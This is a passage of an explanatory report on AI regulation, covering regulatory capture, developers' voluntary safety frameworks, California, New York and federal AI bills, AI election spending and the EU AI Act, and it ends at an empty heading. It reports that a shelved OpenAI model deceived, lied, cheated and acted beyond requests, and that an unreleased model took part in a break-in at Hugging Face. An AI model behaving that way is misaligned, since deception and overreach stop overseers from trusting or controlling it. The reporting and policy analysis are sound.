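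Peltzman, who criticised the drug and car safety laws, offered a weaker version that is easier to defend. As Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains, a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms, which can more easily afford requirements such as proving that a drug works.

However, politics doesn't always favour the biggest firms. Stigler noticed that small firms tend to have more influence over regulators than their market share would suggest. When the government handed out valuable quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas worth 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest got 3.8%.

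### Do large AI developers want to shut out competitors?

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models. Critics accused large developers of wanting licences to exclude start-ups and open models, which anyone can download and run. Open models would be especially vulnerable because they might never satisfy a licensing agency, as their developers can't control or monitor them after release.

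Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a broader version of the charge, arguing that dominant technology companies promote their own practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that smaller rivals will struggle to comply. His main case is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot measure, and industry lobbyists helped soften it. Large companies could absorb the remaining costs more easily than small ones. But Dickinson concedes that the law gave people meaningful new rights and that all this could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith.

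Developers reply that a high threshold protects small firms. OpenAI took this position in *Governance of superintelligence*, which called for strong oversight of the most powerful systems but not for applying "similar standards to technology far below this bar". Suppose a rule costs each developer $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, and a start-up with $20 million would spend half. If the rule covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, the start-up would probably pay nothing.

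This is a good answer for most start-ups, provided the threshold doesn't become outdated, but a weaker one for open models. A large company such as Meta could spend enough on an open model to exceed the threshold. If the rule then discouraged the company from releasing it, the small firms that would have built products on the model would lose out too.

The companies' positions on particular proposals give a better test of their motives than their general statements do:

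| Date | Proposal | What companies said |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Federal licences for the most capable models | OpenAI suggested them |
| August 2024 | SB 1047, California's AI safety bill | OpenAI and Meta opposed it; Anthropic thought that, after amendments, its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| March 2025 | Federal relief from state AI laws | OpenAI asked for it, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government |
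| May 2025 | Government approval before release | Altman told senators it would be "disastrous" for America's lead |
| September 2025 | California's disclosure law | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI had asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| November 2026 | Shared limits on the most capable systems | OpenAI proposed them; Anthropic called for a "speed limit" |

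OpenAI was more favourable to licences before anyone had drafted a bill. A preference for one national rule explains some of its opposition to California's bill, SB 1047, but not Altman's later objection to federal approval. Anthropic's record fits Stigler's theory poorly, because SB 1047 would have bound Anthropic and exempted most of its smaller rivals. But Anthropic already did some of what the bill required, so it may also have wanted its largest competitors to bear the same costs.

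Dickinson cites the clearest support for the critics, a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and recommended banning its models. There may be good security reasons for a ban, but it would also remove a cheap competitor.

OpenAI changed its tone again in 2026. In September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported its appeal for a slower pace. On November 30, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability. This resembles the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. OpenAI proposed a possible scale, based partly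 on how well a model predicts text, but did not say where the limits should be, so it is unclear whether they would restrict OpenAI itself.

### How voluntary safety frameworks work

Several developers have also written rules for themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul 16 companies promised to follow similar ones. Under a typical framework, the company defines dangerous abilities in advance, tests each new model for them, and adds specified safeguards if it finds any. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company is supposed to wait.

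OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches it if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level and needed stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI released the model that month.

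These frameworks are a kind of if-then rule, but the company writes the rule, runs the test, judges the result and can change the rule afterwards. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### The model OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI gave up a model that was meant to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,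 and accessed apps*).

The decision is real but limited evidence that a company's own tests can stop a product. OpenAI already had a strong model on sale and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Outsiders also can't tell how many earlier models fell just short of the same standard and were released anyway.

Cancelling a release doesn't deal with the danger a model poses inside the company either. In July an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after the incident, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company had learned that isolated computers alone could not contain such systems.

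On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

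Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but doesn't show what share of the staff agreed with them. Their concern still deserves weight because they know more about these models than any regulator does, and those who own shares in their employer would probably lose money if it stopped releasing products.

### Why holding back alone is hard

Even executives who agree with their staff have a reason to carry on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms share a market worth $100 billion. Each can release a new model now or spend another year making it safe. If only one releases now, it takes $70 billion of the market. But each early release adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost both firms $100 billion. The table gives one firm's expected result:

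| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| **Firm releases now** | $60 billion | $30 billion |

The firm expects to gain $10 billion by releasing now, whatever its rival does. But if both release now, each ends up with $30 billion instead of the $50 billion it would get if both waited. A $15 billion penalty for early release would make waiting the better choice for both. So a company can sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone, and Altman's support for limits is not hypocritical just because OpenAI keeps building.

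Developers have also used competition to justify their own speed. OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affects society. The argument is plausible for one careful company, but any company can consider itself careful and make the same argument.

A voluntary agreement is possible because there are only a few leading firms. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed pausing in coordination with rivals, but that a consensus might be hard to reach. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new customers for its $200 subscription, so a pause may have seemed to mean giving up less than usual. Competition law is another obstacle, since it may treat an agreement among rivals to delay products as a cartel.

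Some companies have still held back on their own. Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build future ones. Both delays are short, so they probably put little of Anthropic's competitive position at risk, which may be why it could accept them.

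### What would show that self-restraint works

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves, with mixed results. After Three Mile Island, the owners of American reactors set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. It had considerable influence because owners knew that an accident at one plant could close them all, insurers considered its ratings, and a federal regulator could shut down a plant that ignored it. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, by contrast, had no outside audits or real penalties when the researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied it. They found in 2000 that its members had not improved their environmental performance any faster than other firms.

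For AI, the most convincing evidence would be a company keeping a promise against its commercial interest, such as by holding back its best model for a year while a rival was ahead. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine OpenAI's pace. Outsiders can check this only when safety and business pressure conflict. It would also help if companies left their safety thresholds unchanged when a model crossed them, and published a record of every model that failed a test, including those they released after making changes.

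Independent assessors could supply some of this. In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, begin work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers how they handle disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The arrangement will be most useful if the assessors publish something that embarrasses OpenAI and still keep their access. A count of incidents would be harder to interpret, because a company that monitors its models more closely will find more problems.

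The evidence would also have to cover every leading developer. Suppose four firms each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 5% chance. The combined risk is about 5.4% a year. If the four careful firms halve their risk, the total falls only to about 5.2%. If a law instead cuts the fifth firm's risk to 0.1%, the total falls to about 0.5%.

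## The contest over AI safety laws in the United States

States passed the first US laws aimed at frontier AI models. California's legislature passed a strict bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and a milder one in 2025, which he signed. New York also enacted a law in 2025. Since then, the main argument has been over whether Congress should override the states. AI investors, executives and companies have put tens of millions of dollars into the elections that will help settle it.

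### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered only models above its thresholds for cost and computing power. In its final form, developers of those models would have had to:

- write a safety plan, publish a version of it and follow it;
- keep the ability to shut the model down completely;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

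They also could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers. It would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups, as *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes.

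The California Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, before most of the industry had begun to fight it. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz then opposed it, as did the start-up investor Y Combinator, in a letter that more than 140 start-ups also signed. Few start-ups could have afforded to train a model that the bill covered, but many relied on larger companies' open models. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that the law should target people who misuse a model rather than those who develop it. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Elon Musk.

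In August legislators amended the bill, partly to meet requests from Anthropic. They dropped a proposed agency and the criminal penalties for lying to the state. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they had prevented it. The attorney general could no longer seek fines for careless practices until they had caused harm or an imminent threat. This change made the bill depend more on after-the-fact penalties, which are weakest against a disaster that would cost more than any company could pay.

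Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He asked for better evidence and objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller "specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". Nathan Calvin, who had advised on the bill, had already answered that no such law could reach small, specialised models. Newsom's objection was an argument for a broader bill, but the law he signed exactly a year later also put its main duties on the largest developers, so the bill's scope was probably not the main reason for his veto.

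### The narrower laws that passed

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which drew on the expert report that Newsom had commissioned after the veto. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers. It leaves out the vetoed bill's outside audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

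New York's RAISE Act started out much closer to SB 1047. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 included a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then demanded changes, and that December a Transformer headline described her as trying to turn the bill "into an SB 53". Legislators agreed to weaker reporting requirements and smaller fines in return for her signature, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

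| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

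A first violation of SB 1047 could have cost a developer $10 million if the computing for its model cost $100 million. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million, and even $10 million is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

The milder laws passed mainly because they required less of developers. Most large developers already published safety frameworks, so SB 53 largely required them to continue doing so. A revenue threshold was easier for start-ups to understand than a forecast of training costs, and it clearly exempted them. The industry was also divided, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

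Before SB 53, a company could break its published safety promises without penalty. California can now fine it for doing so, but the company still writes the promises and can revise them, so the main weakness of voluntary frameworks remains. Incident reports may prove the more valuable part of these laws, because they could give legislators the evidence that Newsom said was missing in 2024.

### How preemption works as a strategy

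A company that loses in the states can ask Congress to override, or preempt, their laws. A preemptive federal law usually sets either a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The cigarette labelling law that took effect in 1966 set a ceiling on the warnings printed on packs. Congress compromised on car exhaust in 1967 by barring states from setting their own limits for new cars but letting California keep stricter ones.

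A federal ceiling helps companies in two ways. They have one set of rules to follow, which saves money whether the rules are strict or lax. They also have only one legislature to persuade, and if it passes a weak law, no state can strengthen it. It is therefore hard to tell whether a company supports federal regulation sincerely or because it would be weaker than state laws.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to preempt state AI laws. In May, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. LawAI, a legal research group, describes this moratorium as replacing those laws with "essentially nothing". Many Republican state officials objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed the night before and Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main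 champion, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption late in the year, looking for a way to attach it to the annual defence bill, but failed. President Donald Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that the order defied both the voters and Trump's own party in Congress.

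A president can't cancel a state law without an Act of Congress or a court ruling, so the order works mostly by making states afraid of lawsuits and lost funding. The White House also applied pressure directly in early 2026, when it urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Fiefia criticised AI companies' political spending throughout a campaign for the state Senate and won in June.

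### The Great American AI Act

The first serious attempt to combine preemption with federal safety rules came on June 4, 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, together with two more members from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) sets out its main terms:

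- For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still regulate how people use and deploy AI.
- Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks. These would cover the security of their models, their response to incidents and the risks of using models inside the company.
- The frameworks would have to address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in property damage.
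- Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The draft also required twice-yearly audits of the largest developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), so it was stronger on frontier safety than the state laws it would have replaced. SB 53 doesn't require audits, and it sets fines per violation instead of per day. Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", and state attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal version.

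The draft would have taken more from states in other areas. It would have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. For three years, it would also have stopped states from responding to new problems in AI development, and developers might release several generations of models in that time.

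The draft had little support. House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reports. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, though it called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. On June 16, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the draft's preemption of state laws, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling.

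The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the safety provisions and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. A release carried by Capitol Releases describes narrower preemption, independent audits of the largest developers and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive reports of serious incidents. Duties would increase with the size of the developer.

The revision won over some critics. In another statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, policy director at the AI auditing organisation AVERI, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The House sent the bill to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)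 lists it as still in committee.

House plans that emerged in November 2026, after the election, would let states keep laws stronger than the federal ones. Representative Ted Lieu told CNBC in July that many Democrats had backed a recent bill on children's online safety that took the same approach, setting federal privacy standards as a floor. But the House Republican leader, Steve Scalise, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do".

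### Is one national rule better?

The best reason for having a national rule is that a developer trains one frontier model and sells it in every state. A California law therefore in effect governs what people in Ohio can use, although Ohioans can't vote in California. The federal government also has information about cyberattacks and weapons that no state has, and only it can negotiate with other countries.

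So far, the cost of following many state laws is a weaker argument. New York requires a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but most did not pass, and few dealt with frontier models.

The burden could grow, however, if 20 states each required their own paperwork and companies needed legal advice for each state. Like other fixed costs, this would hurt the leading companies' smaller rivals most, so even people who want strict rules have a reason to favor uniform paperwork.

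Opponents of preemption can reply that Congress is slow. State legislatures passed all the frontier safety laws now in force, and the federal draft borrowed heavily from them. A federal ceiling on state laws would have stopped that process in 2024, before anyone knew which provisions were workable. An administration may also not want to enforce a federal law, so it is very important to let state attorneys general enforce it.

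The three-year limit in the June draft doesn't fully resolve this concern, because legislators often renew temporary laws, as Parliament did with its 20-mile-per-hour speed limit. After three years, companies would have built their compliance around the federal rule and have a good practical reason to ask for an extension.

Preemption is easier to defend when Congress replaces a state rule with one at least as strong than when it leaves a gap. LawAI comes close to this position. It thought Congress should not pass the June draft, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Carson likewise told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress produced a comprehensive federal law. The two sides therefore agree more in principle than their campaigns suggest, and disagree mostly about how much Congress must offer the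 states in exchange for preemption.

### Who paid for the election campaigns

Much of the money in this fight has gone through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't donate to or coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), it wants light regulation and a single national set of rules. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors.

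Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Carson leads this network as well as Americans for Responsible Innovation. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, on condition that the money be spent on educating people about policy, not on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to one of the network's super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Both networks support Democrats and Republicans through separate committees.

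Press reports give very different totals for all this because they count different things:

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $250 million | Election spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together |
| Over $200 million | Money that the two main AI networks said they had raised by mid-2026 |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on House and Senate races, 2025–2026 |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main AI networks in primaries |
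| $44 million | Spending by the two main AI networks up to the end of June 2026 |

The $250 million total comes from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). A later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), put the cryptocurrency industry's share at $170 million. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which is consistent with the $79 million that Stan reports from White's database.

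The fundraising total is much larger than the spending total, but less reliable. CNBC got it from the groups, which claimed $125 million for Leading the Future by the end of 2025 and $80 million for Public First Action by June. By April, Leading the Future claimed over $140 million for itself and its affiliates, but its main committee had only about $51 million on hand, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports. That committee then sent $20 million to two affiliates between April and June. Adding up every committee's receipts would count such transfers twice. The $80 million also appears to include $20 million from Anthropic that could not be spent on elections.

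The $79 million is therefore the best single figure for election spending. But White's database, which Citation Needed publishes, covers only federal races, lists direct donations to candidates separately, and excludes lobbying and general advertising about AI policy. In total, the industry spent more than $79 million to influence AI law.

### The New York primary

The networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. He was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version of the RAISE Act, according to CNBC. Leading the Future supported the weaker version that Hochul signed.

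Totals for this race differ too. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counted $21.3 million from the two main networks. Stan's figures total about $23 million, with $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) reached $27 million by including other pro-safety groups, which raised spending for Bores to $19 million. By any of these counts, the side that wanted more regulation lost despite spending more.

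Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres, so his win was not a victory for light regulation. He had been expected to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to help him. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you".

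Leading the Future's attacks may have helped Bores. Calvin, who by then worked for the pro-safety group Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Calvin had an interest in saying so, and the millions spent in support of Bores must also have helped.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that such campaigns are partly messages to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning them that they would become targets if they pushed for AI rules without consulting the industry, and Public First was promising to defend them if they did. If the money worked, the most plausible way is by deterring other legislators, which is also the hardest effect to measure. Election results would not show that a legislator had quietly dropped a bill after seeing $8 million spent against a colleague.

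### What the spending achieved

Both networks' candidates did very well in the primaries, but the networks mostly backed incumbents, who usually win anyway. CNBC found that by early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won, one had lost and two were still awaiting their elections. Every candidate Public First Action had supported had won except Bores. If a group backs 28 candidates who each have a 90% chance of winning without its help, about 25 of them will win even if its money has no effect.

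After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge found. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The industry's largest expenditure on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

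The day after the election, White reported that crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. AI groups lost much less than crypto groups, which spent about $64 million of that total on the Ohio Senate race. The AI spending that White lists in the nine defeats totals about $7 million, or 9% of what AI groups spent in the whole cycle, and includes $960,000 from Public First, which had backed a losing Republican in Alabama.

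The defeats also don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Republicans lost close races that year regardless of who supported them. Hashim (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) judged that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Those measures were mostly about data centres, and voters sided against the data centres in 40 of 41.

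Democrats tested AI as an election issue. Five days before the vote, they announced $4 million of advertising about it in four competitive House districts (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). The national swing makes it hard to tell whether the advertising worked.

The spending seems to have achieved little, and in October OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. It may still have delayed regulation. Congress passed no frontier safety law in 2026, as opponents of regulation wanted, although it might well have passed none without the spending. The cryptocurrency industry's experience is a reason not to dismiss the strategy after one election. Its super PACs spent heavily in 2024, and Congress then passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of digital currency.

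### What could pass after January 2027

Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump, who opposes "robust regulation", will still be president. In an early count, Hashim thought that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. If those numbers hold and every Democrat supports a bill, it will need:

- **4 Republican senators** to reach the 60 votes that usually end a filibuster, the Senate's tactic of blocking a vote by prolonging debate;
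- **11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members** to reach the two-thirds majorities that override a veto.

Trump would probably veto a law that sets strict minimum standards and leaves all state rules in place, and Democrats would struggle to find the 11 Republican senators they need. They would have a better chance if they attached AI provisions to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. They could also pass a law that he would accept. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, Londono (2026) sees the veto threat as a chance to pass light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation.

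The FRONTIER Act, or something like it, looks like the most plausible candidate for a federal AI safety law. It has sponsors from both parties, it affects few companies, and its duties build on what the largest developers already do under state law. Unless Congress passes it in the last weeks of 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Preemption of state laws will be the hard part, since Republicans are likely to want more of it in return for their votes and many Democrats want less. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the election could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Narrow preemption would fit that forecast, with one federal system for frontier audits and incident reports and state control of everything else.

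Democrats could instead wait for a president who would sign a stronger law. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (December 1), Trahan argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms and should not have to wait until 2028 to get them. The steamboat law of 1838 shows the risk of settling for a weak law, since Congress took 14 years to replace it. But the risk depends a good deal on whether a modest federal law would let states set stricter rules. If it did, California and New York could keep improving on it while Congress argued. Otherwise, everyone would have to wait for Congress.

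## The European Union's AI Act: passed early, then partly delayed

The European Union (EU) regulated AI without waiting for a disaster or for the U.S. Congress to act. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws and enforces many of them, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. By December 2026 the Commission could demand access to the most capable AI models and order their developers to fix problems, powers that Congress has not given any American agency. But by then the EU had postponed the core of the original proposal, the rules for hiring software, credit scoring and other risky uses of AI.

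### A law that sorted AI by its use

The Commission treated an AI system as a product and set rules according to what the product was for. Its proposal had four tiers:

- **Banned uses**, such as public authorities scoring people on their social behaviour.
- **High-risk uses**, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or controlling the safety features of a lift. Suppliers would have to assess the risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, and check that the system complied before selling it.
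- **Uses that required disclosure.** For example, people would have to know when they were talking to a chatbot.
- **Everything else**, with no new duties.

This suited the AI that most businesses used in 2021. A program that ranked job applicants did nothing else, and officials had a good idea of the harm it could do, because discrimination in hiring existed long before computers.

A general-purpose model has many uses. Suppose a small company had used OpenAI's GPT-3 to build a tool for ranking job applicants. Under the proposal, the company would have been responsible for the quality of training data that only OpenAI had seen. OpenAI would have had no such duty, because it did not sell GPT-3 as hiring software. The high-risk rules would not have covered dangers outside the listed uses, such as a model helping criminals break into computers.

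The Collingridge dilemma only partly explains this gap. OpenAI had opened access to GPT-3 ten months before the proposal, and it was already clear that one model could do many jobs, although few people expected such models to become consumer products so soon.

### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each amend a proposal and then negotiate a final text. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, suggested leaving general-purpose systems outside the Act unless someone put them to a regulated use. France and the Czech Republic, which chaired the Council in 2022, moved toward including them. That December, six days after ChatGPT's release, the governments agreed to apply some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. Parliament went further in June 2023, voting for duties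 on the underlying models.

American developers wanted the duties to fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, according to a document that *Time* magazine published the next year. In May 2023, the same month that Sam Altman suggested licences to the U.S. Senate, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He took this back within days. In June more than 150 European executives, including some from Siemens and Airbus, warned that Parliament's version of the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness.

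The most serious challenge came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which proposed in November 2023 that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had argued against strict rules for models. The negotiations nearly failed over this dispute but produced a deal in December.

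The three governments did not get self-regulation. Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents. But companies can comply more easily by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted after consulting them and others. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed it.

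The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. DeepSeek's R1 would have fallen below both thresholds. However, the Commission can classify a smaller model as carrying systemic risk, or raise or lower the Act's threshold, without a new Act.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects that only a few frontier developers can confidently assess whether a model crosses the threshold. This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because the rule is meant for those developers.

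### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU always planned to phase in the Act's duties. In July 2026 it moved several dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since July 27.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
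| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" systems | None | December 2026 |

According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission wanted to delay the duties for high-risk uses until technical standards and other support were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. That was probably wise, because company employees help write the standards, and the Commission's condition would have given industry some control over when the duties began.

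The delay will also have effects after it ends. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) generally lets a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start keep selling the same model without meeting them. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years, although a significant change to its design would end the exemption.

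Legislators loosened the Act in other ways too. They moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. They also reduced the information a company must register publicly when it decides that its system in a high-risk field is not high-risk. The Commission had proposed ending this registration.

In the same law, however, EU lawmakers banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks the ban by selling a system designed to make such material, or one that foreseeably makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards.

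The Commission's November 2025 proposal had no such ban. Legislators added it after people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and post them on the social network X around New Year. The ban applied from December 2, 2026, about 11 months after the scandal. It had the same political advantages as the American Take It Down Act.

### Who wanted the delay

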